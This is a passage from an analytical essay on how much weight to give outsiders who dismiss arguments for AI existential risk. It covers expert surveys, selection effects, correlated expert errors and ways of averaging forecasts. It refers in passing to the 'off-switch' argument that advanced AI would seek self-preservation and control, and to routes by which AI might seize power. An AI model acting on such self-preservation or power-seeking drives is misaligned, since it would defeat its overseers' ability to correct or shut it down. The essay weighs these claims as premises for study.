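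With these inputs, about nine rejections from people who had not read the argument would lower the bystander's credence as much as one rejection from somebody who had. This assumes the nine reached their opinions independently. If they all dismissed the argument because it reminded them of the same film, the other eight rejections would add almost nothing to the first.

The figures for the outsider who has not read the argument may still give his opinion too much weight. On those figures, he accepts the argument 15% of the time if it is sound and 5% of the time if it is not, so his acceptance would raise the bystander's credence to 75%. It is hard to believe that the opinion of somebody who doesn't know what the argument is could be such strong evidence. More likely, he accepts or rejects it for reasons unconnected with its soundness, such as whether he likes science fiction, in which case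 his opinion should not change anybody's credence.

### How many AI experts know the argument

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), Severin Field tried to find out how familiar people in AI are with the insiders' ideas. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 experts took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

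The respondents were more worried than the public argument between famous scientists might suggest. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's abstract gives 78%). But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, since someone can think a risk deserves attention and still think that other people exaggerate it.

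Before asking for these opinions, Field asked the experts how well they knew certain terms. One was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. It is the technical name for steps 3 and 4 of the off-switch argument. Only 21% said they knew at least a fair amount about it, while 63% of all the experts and 70% of the academics had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The abstract understates their familiarity by reporting that only 21% "had heard of" the term.

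People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The difference was clearer for *scalable oversight* (methods for keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people). Among those who knew that term, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

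Field suggests that some experts are unconcerned because they do not know the research. If so, insiders have good reason to discount those experts' opinions and to expect them to worry more if they read more. But knowing the research would also correlate with worry if people who were already worried chose to read about the subject. People rarely come across a term like coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) unless they seek out such material. Safety researchers learn these terms for their jobs, and those in the survey strongly rejected the statement that the risks are overstated. There were only about ten of them, most from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study, but they could account for a good part of a correlation this weak across the whole sample.

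Experts can also know an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Some of those who agreed had presumably worked out a version of the argument themselves or met it under another name. Machine-learning experts do not know all the terms in their own field either. 41% were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in more advanced courses.

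Many respondents also had a reason for doubt unrelated to instrumental convergence. Field found that 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Someone familiar with instrumental convergence can still have these doubts.

Field ran a small experiment that bears on whether outsiders reject the argument because they don't know it. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts and asked for their opinions before and after they read it. One text was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who shares many of the insiders' fears. Another was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future. The other two were Bill Joy's older warning about new technologies and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but too little for Field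 to conclude that the reading had any effect.

This is only weak evidence against the ignorance explanation. Field told participants that the reading would take less than five minutes, which is too little time to close a large inferential distance. Only 87 people continued past the reading to the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text.

A better study would recruit AI researchers who do not know the insiders' argument and randomly assign half of them to a course of perhaps twenty hours on it. The others would spend as long on an unrelated topic in AI. Investigators would check that the first group could explain the argument afterwards, then compare the two groups' estimates immediately and again after six months. The first group should end up more worried if ignorance keeps people calm, but the course should change little if people study the argument because they are already worried,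 since chance would have decided who took it. If answers varied as widely as they did in Field's survey, the study would need about 90 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a half-point difference on his five-point scale.

Even a clear result would show only that the course persuades people, which it could do even if its conclusion were false. So a third group should study the argument together with the best criticisms of it. If this group understood the argument as well as the first group but worried no more than the group that had not studied it, insiders could no longer blame scepticism on ignorance of the argument.

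### "You have not read enough"

Insiders can use inferential distance to explain anyone's disagreement. By May 2009, LessWrong users were citing Yudkowsky's essay in a discussion titled "Dissenting Views". When Kruel posted his doubts the next year, many who answered sent him back to Yudkowsky's essays. The main collection, the Sequences, contains several hundred posts, mostly about how to reason rather than about AI. "Read the Sequences" became a stock reply on the site.

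This was partly fair in Kruel's case, since he had admitted that he could not judge the argument. But reading another hundred essays by the same author would not give him the data and outside review he had found missing. Shulman's reply about Chalmers and Hanson was more useful to him.

There is no agreed way to measure inferential distance, so an insider can always claim that a critic has more to learn. However much the critic has read, the insider can say that he missed the important essays or failed to absorb them. An astrologer could say the same to an astronomer. In the same way, a listener who notices a gap in an expert's argument may decide that the gap is probably in his own knowledge. That is often wise, but if he does it every time, he will never find an expert's mistakes.

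An insider who thinks a critic has missed something should be able to say what it is. The critic can check a reply like "You assume that the machine needs feelings, and step 1 explains why it doesn't" in a minute. An insider who just says "Read the Sequences" is asking for months of work without telling the critic what he got wrong, and a busy professor's refusal doesn't show that he is closed-minded.

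People can sometimes reasonably reject an argument they have not read. A physicist can reject a design for a perpetual-motion machine without studying the drawings, because she knows that energy is conserved and that physicists have tested this thoroughly. An outsider could reject the insiders' conclusion in the same way if he knew something equally well established that ruled it out, but there is no such law about AI. General rules such as "most predictions of doom fail" have too many exceptions to settle the matter, although they can justify starting with a probability below 50%.

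### Long chains

A long argument is hard to follow and has many places where it can go wrong. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Someone who learns the steps one at a time over several years may not notice this. Each seems likely enough to build on, and by the tenth he has forgotten that he was only fairly sure of the first. Kruel was making this point when he called the SIAI's estimates a castle in the air.

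Yudkowsky pointed out that some scientific conclusions are a hundred steps away from what everybody knows. If each step were 90% certain, the conclusion would have a 0.003% chance of being right. Scientists can rely on such conclusions because they test the steps along the way. If each step is 99.9% certain, the conclusion still has about a 90% chance of being right. The steps in the off-switch argument have been tested far less, especially for systems more capable than people.

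Insiders reply that multiplying in this way is often a mistake, because the steps are not independent. Suppose one step is that AI will become better than people at scientific research, and another is that it will become better at breaking into computers. If the first comes true, the second becomes much more likely, so a critic who gives both 90% and multiplies them is counting the same doubt twice. If he knows only that each of ten steps has a 90% chance, the chance that all are true could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on how they are connected. To get a single answer, he has to estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones are true.

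Insiders also reply that not every step is necessary, since a catastrophe could happen in more than one way. An AI system might seize control by force, or people might hand over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back. With two independent routes at 35% each, the chance of at least one would be about 58%. But both routes require very capable AI, so they share some steps. If each route has ten steps that are each 90% likely, and the first five are shared, the chance of at least one drops to about 49%.

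The arithmetic in the replies is correct, and it means critics cannot refute the case just by counting its steps. Anyone could make the case look unlikely by splitting it into twenty steps and giving each a 90% chance, or make a happy ending look unlikely by listing everything that has to go right. But the replies do not show that the probability is high. An insider who relies on them still has to say which steps tend to occur together and which are unnecessary. A critic does better to attack one step that every route requires. If he can show that its chance is 10%, the whole case can be no more likely than that.

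### Arguments that people cannot refute

An outsider may also follow the argument, find no mistake, and still refuse to believe it. Insiders tend to find this maddening, but Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's best-known writers, defends it in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). A friend had complained to him that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander at first agreed that anyone shown a valid argument should accept its conclusion, but a few hours later he decided that this would be a terrible idea.

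When Scott Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history in a way that professional historians reject. The book seemed obviously right to him. So did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped being persuaded by each in turn only when he read other cranks. They were almost as convincing as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted each other, so he knew that some convincing arguments about ancient history had to be false. Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments in that field and should accept what professors of archaeology believe. He calls this epistemic learned helplessness.

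As in the example with the likelihood ratios, if a false argument would seem just as convincing to him as a true one, the ratio is 1, and finding an argument convincing should not change his credence. He thinks most people are usually wrong to act on an argument merely because they cannot answer it, since any clever salesman or politician could then talk them into anything. He adds that even the cleverest people he knows do not live by every argument they have failed to refute. One such argument is the simulation argument, which concludes that we may well be living inside a computer.

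A law student who commented on Alexander's essay gave the example of *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld a eugenics law on compulsory sterilisation. Almost everybody involved had arguments that seemed very good at the time. Pierce Butler, the only dissenter, gave no reasons. Looking back, the student thought Butler was right but could not tell whether he had reached that position because of his Catholicism, his bad temper or luck.

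An outsider who cannot refute the case for AI takeover has a respectable reason not to reorganise his life around it. But if he rejects the argument for that reason, he would have rejected it whether or not it was sound, so his rejection gives other people no information. A bystander who starts at 50% should stay there. Butler's dissent had the same defect, because it gave the other judges no reason they could weigh.

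The policy is also harder to apply to AI risk than to ancient history. Alexander could defer to professors of archaeology, who largely agree that Velikovsky was wrong. Someone who distrusts his own judgment about AI takeover will find that the experts disagree and that no group of them has a record of being right about it. He can still test himself as Alexander did with the cranks, by reading the best case for expecting a catastrophe and then the best case against it. If both convince him completely, he has learned that he is a poor judge of the question.

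Many insiders joined the community after reading a long series of well-written essays. They too should ask whether equally good essays for a false conclusion would have persuaded them just as easily. If so, the fact that they were persuaded is no evidence for the conclusion. Alexander does not think everybody should give up on arguments. He is glad that some people take strange ones seriously, because only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong.

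### A test for the informed contrarian

To find out whether an outsider has understood the argument, an insider should ask him to restate it. The insider's own sense of how well he explained it is unreliable, since the tappers in Newton's study greatly overestimated how often listeners would recognize the songs they tapped. Asking the outsider whether he understood is not much better, because a person who has misunderstood an argument usually thinks he has understood it.

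An outsider counts as informed if he can restate the argument in a way its proponents accept and name the premise he rejects. If his estimate is still very different from theirs, he is an *informed contrarian*. Hanson, who spent years debating Yudkowsky, could pass this test. An engineer who says that the insiders expect machines to become conscious and turn on their makers would fail it, because the insiders would not accept that as their argument.

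The second half of the test matters because somebody can memorise an argument and still reject it for no reason. It can also show that a disagreement is smaller than it looks. One of the experts in Field's survey wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" He names a claim he rejects, but many versions of the insiders' argument do not depend on that claim. If he thinks another approach would work in thirty years, he disagrees with insiders about the date but might agree with them about everything else. An economist might instead say that companies would spot dangerous behaviour and withdraw the product before it did lasting harm. He would be rejecting a premise that most versions do require, and an insider could then ask what makes him so sure.

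Because insiders decide whether the restatement is good enough, they could abuse the test by turning down every version that makes their argument look weak. There are a few ways to prevent this:

- The outsider and the insiders agree beforehand on which version of the argument he is restating, because insiders disagree among themselves.
- The insiders judge the restatement before they learn what he thinks of it, and ideally along with some that other insiders have written.
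- If they turn it down, they have to mark the sentence that is wrong and write a better one, which he may then use.

The last rule also helps the insiders, who find out how their explanation sounded to someone else. In *Lifting the curse of knowing*, psychologists studied this kind of feedback using sarcastic remarks. Participants had private information about whether an event had gone well or badly, and had to guess whether a listener would take a speaker's remark about it as sarcastic. They tended to answer as if the listener knew what they knew. The psychologists expected this to stop when participants learned how listeners had actually taken the remarks, and they report that feedback improves people's ability to take another person's perspective.

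The test fits on a page and takes an afternoon. In the example with made-up numbers, a bystander who hears that an outsider rejects the argument, but doesn't know whether the outsider has understood it, should lower his confidence from 50% to 40%. If the outsider then passes the test, the bystander's confidence should fall to 27%. If the outsider fails, it should return to 47%, however famous the outsider is. An insider who wants critics to meet this standard should be able to meet it himself, by writing out the economist's reasons for estimating 1% in words the economist would accept.

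## How much agreement inside a community proves

An economist who can restate the insiders' argument and still puts the risk at 1% will soon hear that hundreds of people have studied the subject for years and think he is wrong. How much their agreement proves depends on how they came to agree. It may be that hardly anyone takes up the subject without first finding the argument convincing, or that most of them learned it from the same essays and picked up the same mistake. In either case, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The third premise of the argument for giving outsiders' opinions heavy weight, that outsiders don't make the same errors as insiders, depends on whether something like this has happened.

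### A thousand readers

Suppose 1,000 people come across the insiders' argument, and the 100 who find it convincing go to work on AI risk. A pollster who then surveys the field will find that all 100 members accept the argument. He would have found the same if the argument were unsound, because people who reject it don't join. Since the result is equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), the poll should not change his credence in the argument.

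He would learn more from the share who accepted the argument among everyone who studied it, including those who then left. That share is not simply 100 in 1,000. Some of the 900 gave up after a few pages, and others may have accepted the argument but preferred to remain dentists. The numbers could fall in very different ways:

| What the 1,000 readers did | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the argument and joined the field | 100 | 100 |
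| Accepted it but kept their old jobs | 200 | 0 |
| Studied it and rejected it | 100 | 300 |
| Gave up after a few pages | 600 | 600 |
| Share who accepted it, among those who studied it | 75% | 25% |

The pollster would meet the same 100 people in both cases. Nobody keeps a register of readers who lost interest in AI risk, so he can't tell which column is closer to the truth. Even if he knew the share of readers who were persuaded, he would have to compare it with the share of careful readers that a bad argument of this kind usually persuades. A figure of 25% would be a good sign if that share is a tenth, but a bad sign if it is half.

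Outsiders have the same problem in reverse. A poll of informed contrarians will find that they all reject the argument, because anyone who accepts it isn't counted as a contrarian. Similarly, when a critic reports that every sensible person he knows thinks AI takeover is nonsense, they may agree only because he chooses friends who share his view.

None of this makes the insiders wrong. People who think vaccines are useless rarely become immunologists, yet immunologists can point to trials in which vaccines worked, and their agreement adds little to that evidence. Insiders have no such trials for AI takeover, so their case depends more on their agreement.

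The real field is also more mixed than the example. An engineer may join a safety team because he likes the technical problems or the salary, and insiders disagree considerably about how large the risk is. But selection can raise a field's typical estimate even when its members disagree. If nine careful readers estimate the risk at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 6%, 10%, 20% and 50%, their median is 3%. If everyone above 5% then goes to work on the problem, the four people in the field have a median of 15%, although nobody has reasoned badly or changed his mind.

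### Philosophers of religion

Philosophers of religion are a useful parallel because there are figures on their views. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers (the philosopher whom Shulman mentioned to Kruel), about 67% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism. People often cite this statistic in online arguments about God. The essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that it is too quick to conclude from this that the case for believing in God is weak.

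Among surveyed philosophers who chose either theism or atheism, 78% of those specialising in religion were theists, compared with 17% of the rest. No other subject in the survey divided specialists from other philosophers so sharply. Whether a novice becomes a theist or an atheist will therefore depend on whether they trust the specialists or follow the majority of all philosophers.

Among specialists in religion, 78% are theists, compared with 17% of the others. The specialists may know better arguments, or people who already believe in God may be keener to study the subject. For selection to explain the whole gap, a theist would have to be about 17 times as likely as an atheist to specialise in religion, since the odds of theism are about 3.5 (0.78/0.22) among specialists and about 0.2 (0.17/0.83) among the others. That is a large factor, but few atheists want to spend their careers studying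 a God they think does not exist.

Philosophers may seldom change their minds about whether God exists. Among those surveyed in both 2009 and 2020, 10.1% were theists in 2009 and 10.7% in 2020. This fits selection better than persuasion, but the evidence is weak because most of these philosophers did not specialise in religion, and conversions in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

Draper and Nichols, in *Diagnosing Bias in Philosophy of Religion*, suspect something worse than selection. They think group bias, which they connect with the way religion binds people into coalitions, damages inquiry in the field. *On Epistemic Partisanship* (2021) replies that people who start from different prior probabilities can reasonably reach different conclusions without any bias. Suppose two philosophers agree that an argument triples the odds that God exists. If both reason correctly, the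 one who started at 10% should move to 25%, and the one who started at 80% should move to 92%.

The reply may show that the specialists aren't biased, but it doesn't help a novice who wants to rely on their agreement. If they agree because of what they believed before they studied the subject, he can learn from their agreement who chose to study it, but nothing about God.

A large majority of specialists can agree without their agreement being evidence, but AI risk may not be such a case. Many philosophers of religion presumably grew up with their faith, whereas hardly anybody grows up believing in AI takeover, and Hinton came to his fears after decades of building neural networks. Non-specialists aren't neutral either. A devout student may choose a seminary over a philosophy department, and someone who thinks AI will kill everyone may refuse to help build it, which would leave the people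 in machine-learning departments a little less worried on average.

### Who writes the arguments

Selection also affects which arguments a bystander hears. In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, tried to explain why estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 made him uneasy. His own estimate was about 10%, and he had spent time around the LessWrong community, including at a rationality camp for young people. But he saw a small, clever community that had spent years developing arguments for the danger of AI, and no community that had put as much work into arguments against it.

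Sempere quotes a discussion within Samotsvety, his forecasting group, in which somebody compared insiders with Christian apologists. An apologist has an answer to every common objection, and most of his opponents have never heard the answers, so he sincerely feels he is winning. But far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on attacking it, so a fair-minded reader who compares what each side has written will probably find the apologists' case stronger, whether or not they are right.

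The same thing could happen with AI risk because of how sceptics behave. Someone who hears the case and thinks the chance is one in a million will not spend his career saying so. He will "bounce off", as the forecaster puts it, and do something else. Examples in the discussion include neuroscientists who doubt that bigger networks will produce the abilities that matter, machine-learning engineers who find progress slow, and policy experts who expect things to turn out safe by default. If an insider argues with one of them at a party, the sceptic will have just thought of his objection, while the insider will have had a reply ready for years. The objection will sound weak, but nobody knows how good it would have been after five years' work.

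Sempere had also heard ardent insiders remark that each newcomer rejects their theory for a different reason, so they have to convince people one at a time. Insiders may take this as a sign that the objections are weak, but several objections that are each unlikely to be right can together make an argument likely to fail. Suppose ten critics each raise a different objection that has a 15% chance of being right, and any one of them would defeat the argument. The insider will probably be right in each exchange, but if the objections are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Insiders can fairly answer that critics' objections overlap, just as critics should admit that the steps in a long argument do. Sempere's point is that somebody has to weigh all the evidence on both sides together, which a series of one-to-one debates does not do.

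The comparison with apologists is weaker evidence than it may seem, as the forecaster who made it knew. Defenders of evolution once kept a website answering creationist objections, and they were right. Early supporters of any correct but unpopular theory would also have looked one-sided. He placed AI risk somewhere between evolutionary biology and Time Cube, a notorious crank theory, at a point where selection deserves serious attention. He suggested asking whether people move towards a view as they learn more about it, rather than which side has more answers. Field's survey gives some evidence that they do for AI risk, though people who are already worried may simply read more.

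Sempere acknowledges weaknesses in his essay. He was reacting to ideas he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held, and he knew that putting a feeling into words can turn into rationalizing it. He doesn't count the arguments or hours on either side. He also expected his essay to face the imbalance it described, because he had spent a few days writing it and the AI safety community could easily spend several weeks, collectively, arguing against it. A funder could reduce the imbalance by paying a few able sceptics to work on their case for two years.

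### Pressure, pay and publicity

According to Sempere, people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many insiders live, often came to rate AI risk higher. He suspected that leading figures there treated high estimates as a mark of rationality, which gave newcomers a social reason to find the arguments convincing. He added that taking people away from their normal surroundings makes them more willing to accept strange beliefs, true or false.

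People may move because they are already becoming more worried, or they may hear better arguments once they arrive. Sempere has no figures that would separate these explanations from social pressure. A researcher could ask people for their estimates before they move, during their stay, and a year after they leave. If the estimates rise after people arrive and fall after they leave, while the arguments stay the same, the people around them probably account for much of the change.

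Social pressure can also determine how people respond to a particular argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had broken the case for AI catastrophe into steps, a method that tends to give lower estimates of the risk. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that the method was biased, and people in Sempere's circle expected Sempere to agree. Sempere thought it might be biased, but also that a catastrophe might require several things to go wrong, and he wanted to give both possibilities some weight.

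Sempere quotes a harsher account from a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. After leaving, the co-founder said that one purpose of the workshops, often hidden, had been to make participants frightened of AI risk and perhaps recruit them. This is one former leader's opinion. Sempere lowered his estimate partly because of what he had seen at the camp, but he did not expect others to draw the same conclusion from his experience.

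Money pushes insiders toward the same conclusions. AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* contains conversations with researchers who all spend at least some of their working time on reducing the risk. According to the introduction, they are experts on the evidence but have an incentive to interpret it as stronger than it is. AI Impacts therefore presents the interviews as evidence for the claims about risk, not as an unbiased review. An engineer whose shares would lose value if the public became alarmed about AI has an incentive to interpret the evidence as weaker than it is.

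Nobody knows whether these two incentives are equally strong, so they may not cancel out. But they make the safety researcher and the engineer likely to overlook different mistakes. Listening to both gives a bystander some protection against each kind of mistake, which he would not get from two safety researchers or two engineers.

The bystander should also ask how he heard of a particular outsider. Suppose 200 competent economists have looked into AI risk, and their estimates range from 0.1% to 30%, with half below 3%. A podcast host who wants a lively sceptic will invite the economist at 0.1%, while an editor who wants a frightening headline will call the one at 30%. An economist who says "perhaps 3%, but I'm not sure" would be a dull guest, so few people will hear her. If the bystander treats the podcast guest as a typical economist, he will lower his credence much too far. He would learn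 more by picking a name from a list of economists and writing to that person, though some would not reply, which is also a problem for formal studies.

### What shared mistakes do to large numbers

When several people are wrong in the same direction for the same reason, statisticians call their errors correlated. Some of the concepts insiders use may have produced such errors. MIRI began its work in the 2000s, before the success of deep learning. Many of the early arguments Sempere absorbed started from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reasoner, or from a much more powerful version of Eurisko, an early program that could revise its own rules. People who thought about such machines came to expect systems with alien values that would seek unlimited power, plan expertly, and turn on their makers at the right moment. Sempere thinks some of these fears apply to deep learning, but he isn't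 sure which. If the main ones don't apply, everybody who learned the subject through them has probably overestimated the risk, and a bystander wouldn't correct for that error by asking more of them.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that sources with correlated errors are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number is often remarkably low.

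The result for equally good sources is easy to derive. Let each person's error have a variance (the average of the squared error) of 1, and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. If r is positive, each error behaves like the sum of a part that everyone shares, with variance r, and a private part with variance 1 − r. When a bystander averages n opinions, the private parts tend to cancel, so their variance falls to (1 − r)/n. The shared part stays where it was. The variance of the average is therefore

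r + (1 − r)/n = [1 + (n − 1)r]/n

The average of k independent people would have a variance of 1/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people to whom the n correlated ones are equivalent:

k = n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

No matter how many insiders agree, they can't be worth more than 1/r independent ones, where r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.8, ten insiders are worth 1.22 independent ones, twenty are worth 1.23, and the limit for any number of them is 1.25.

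| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 people | Worth of 20 people | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | None |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, found the same pattern when experts state probabilities, although in some cases he could only set bounds on the equivalent number. He wanted training methods that would leave experts with fairly independent opinions. A safety organisation could try this by asking recruits to write down an estimate and their reasons before reading anyone else's.

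Studies have found correlations between experts both above and below 0.8. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite earlier studies in which the correlation ran from 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. In another study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many advertising pages it would sell in a year. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average.

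Broomell and Budescu also built a mathematical model of where such correlations come from. Two judges agree more when the clues they use point the same way and when they give those clues similar weights, and they agree less when either of them is erratic. In the simplest case, both give the same clues identical weights and differ only through random noise. If the noise in each judge's opinion has a quarter of the variance of the part that comes from the clues, their opinions correlate at 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. The opinions of two insiders who have read the same dozen essays and found the same ones convincing may correlate at close to 0.8.

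But experts can also agree because they are right. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, gives the example of volcanologists, whose forecasts of an eruption's volume in cubic metres will all be large because eruptions are large. The important question is whether their errors are correlated. To measure that, he used 40 panels with 698 experts, who had given ranges for 586 quantities whose true values later became known. For each answer, he recorded where in the expert's range the true value fell. If it fell near the top for everybody on a panel, they had all guessed too low. On this measure, the average correlation between experts was 0.39, well below the figures that Broomell and Budescu cite.

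By Clemen and Winkler's formula, a panel of 17, about the average size in Cooke's data, would then be worth a little over two independent experts. Cooke also found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. He advises people who want better forecasts to look for better experts rather than more of them. He could identify the better experts by scoring them on questions with known answers, which nobody can do for AI takeover.

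### The outsider's share of the weight

If the opinions of a large group of insiders are worth little more than the opinion of one, an outsider may have a lot to add even if he is a worse judge. Measuring estimates in *log-odds* helps to work out how much. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 20% has −1.4, 1% has −4.6 and 0.1% has −6.9. On this scale, going from 10% to 1% is about as big a change as going from 1% to 0.1%, although the first is a drop of 9 percentage points and the second a drop of only 0.9.

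A person's error here is the difference between their log-odds and the log-odds an ideal reasoner would reach from the evidence available today. Suppose each insider's error has a variance of 1, so their odds are typically off by a factor of about 2.7. Suppose also that the outsider, who knows less, has an error variance of 2, so their odds are typically off by a factor of about 4.

Write A for the variance of the insiders' average and B for the variance of the outsider's error. C is the covariance between the two errors, a measure of how far they go wrong together. If the bystander gives the outsider a weight w and the insiders 1 − w, the variance of his combined estimate is

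V = (1 − w)²A + w²B + 2w(1 − w)C

He wants V to be as small as possible. Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives

−2(1 − w)A + 2wB + 2(1 − 2w)C = 0

and solving for w gives

w = (A − C)/(A + B − 2C)

If ten insiders each have an error variance of 1 and their errors correlate at 0.8, their average has a variance of 0.82, the same as the average of 1.22 independent insiders. An outsider with an error variance of 2 who shares none of their error should get 0.82/2.82, or 29%, of the weight, which lowers the variance of the combined estimate to 0.58. Adding an eleventh insider instead would lower it only to 0.818, so the outsider improves the estimate more than a hundred times as much despite being a worse judge.

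He loses much of this advantage if he shares some of their mistakes. With a covariance of 0.5, his weight falls to 0.32/1.82, or 18%, and the combined variance is 0.76. Here are four cases, each with ten insiders and one outsider:

| Situation | Outsider's weight | Variance of the insiders' average alone | Variance after adding him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders correlate at 0.8, and he shares none of their error | 29% | 0.82 | 0.58 |
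| The same, but his error has a covariance of 0.5 with theirs | 18% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Insiders correlate at only 0.2, and he shares none of their error | 12% | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Insiders correlate at 0.8, he shares none of their error, but his own variance is 8 | 9% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

A covariance of 0.82 would reduce the outsider's weight to zero. His error would then include all of the insiders' shared error plus some of his own, so the bystander would gain nothing by listening to him. An example might be a journalist who looks like an outsider but got all his ideas about AI from insiders, and lowered their figure because it sounded too high.

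The formula also shows that insiders would need outsiders less if their own errors were less correlated. With a correlation of only 0.2 among ten insiders, the same outsider would get 12% of the weight. A field whose members had reached their views by different routes would therefore have better reason to pay less attention to outsiders.

### Two ways to average

Once the bystander has chosen a weight, he still has to decide what to average. Suppose the insiders' average is 20%, the outsider gives 0.1%, and the outsider's weight is 29%. Averaging the probabilities gives

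0.71 × 20% + 0.29 × 0.1% = 14%

Averaging the log-odds gives

0.71 × (−1.39) + 0.29 × (−6.91) = −2.99

which is a probability of 4.8%. The bystander has used the same two opinions and the same weight, and one answer is about three times the other.

They differ because the two scales treat small probabilities differently. In percentage points, 0.1% is almost the same as zero, so the average of the probabilities would still be 14% if the outsider said one in a million, and no sceptic with a weight of 29% could bring it lower. In log-odds, one in a million is far below 0.1%, and using it would lower the average to 0.7%.

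Averaging probabilities makes sense when the disagreement is about which picture of the world is correct. Suppose the outsider thinks companies would spot dangerous behaviour and withdraw the product in time, and the insiders disagree. If the outsider is right, the risk is about 0.1%, and if the insiders are right, it is about 20%. A bystander who gives the outsider a 29% chance of being right should put the risk at about 14%. The 29% is the probability of a claim about companies, so it need not match a weight that came from comparing variances, and the bystander should estimate it separately.

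Averaging log-odds makes sense when everyone is interpreting the same evidence with some random error, such as two forecasters who accept the same story but estimate the numbers differently. The bystander then wants the errors to cancel. The weights in the last table serve the same purpose, so if he uses them, he should average log-odds.

This method handles extreme estimates badly. The log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so if Hayes's zero received any weight, the combined answer would also be zero. As Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out, nobody can use a track record to tell which very small figure is right, yet changing the outsider's estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand raises the log-odds average from 0.7% to 4.8%. A bystander can ask the outsider whether he really means one in a million or just "very unlikely", and can decide in advance to treat any figure below, say, 0.1%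 as 0.1%.

Averaging probabilities is often the better way to handle informed contrarians, because they usually reject a particular premise. It tends to work less well for a superforecaster who gives a low probability without naming a premise they reject.

### The correlations nobody has measured

All these weights depend on correlations that nobody has measured for AI risk. Cooke needed hundreds of quantities with known values to estimate how correlated his experts' errors were, and there are none for AI takeover. Figures from sports and medicine are only a rough guide here.

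Researchers could start by collecting insiders' old forecasts that can now be checked, covering what AI systems would be able to do and how quickly firms would adopt them. They could see whether the people who were wrong mostly erred in the same direction, then do the same for economists. This would show how much each group's errors about technology have in common, although people who share mistakes about machines may still make different ones about whether anyone could control them.

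Without measurements of how strongly insiders' errors correlate and how much an outsider knows, people can choose the assumptions that suit them. An insider who wants to ignore the outsider can assume that insiders' errors hardly correlate and that the outsider knows very little, while an outsider who wants to be heard can assume the opposite. Both should at least agree that ten insiders with similar reading lists count for less than ten independent judges, and that an outsider's opinion deserves less weight if he got his ideas from the insiders.

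Outsiders also share errors with each other. They may remember the same robot films and failed prophecies of doom, or have learned the same models of economic growth. If ten outsiders, each with a variance of 2, made independent errors, they would deserve 80% of the weight against the ten insiders in the example. If their errors correlated at 0.8, they would deserve 33%, only slightly more than the 29% one outsider would deserve alone.

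Outside experts may also share errors with the insiders. Sempere wanted to know what people in the AI industry conclude from working with the latest models, but found it hard to tell because many had already heard the safety community's concerns. A bystander with time for three outside opinions would therefore do better to ask an economist, a specialist in industrial accidents and a historian of military coups than to ask three economists. He should also ask each of them where they first heard about AI risk.

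## How far to move when an informed outsider disagrees

Suppose the economist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% is competent, has passed the restatement test and did not get his ideas from insiders. The safety researcher, who puts it at 20%, has heard his reasons and finds them weak. If the fourth premise of the argument for heavy weight is true, she should still move a good deal towards him, just because someone like him disagrees. She may feel that she has already given his reasons the weight they deserve and that his number adds nothing.

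Philosophers have argued about this since the early 2000s, mostly using examples much simpler than AI.

### Two answers to one restaurant bill

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines five friends who add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. One of them works out in his head that each share is $43, while another gets $45. These two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Neither is tired, and neither has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks that both should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely.

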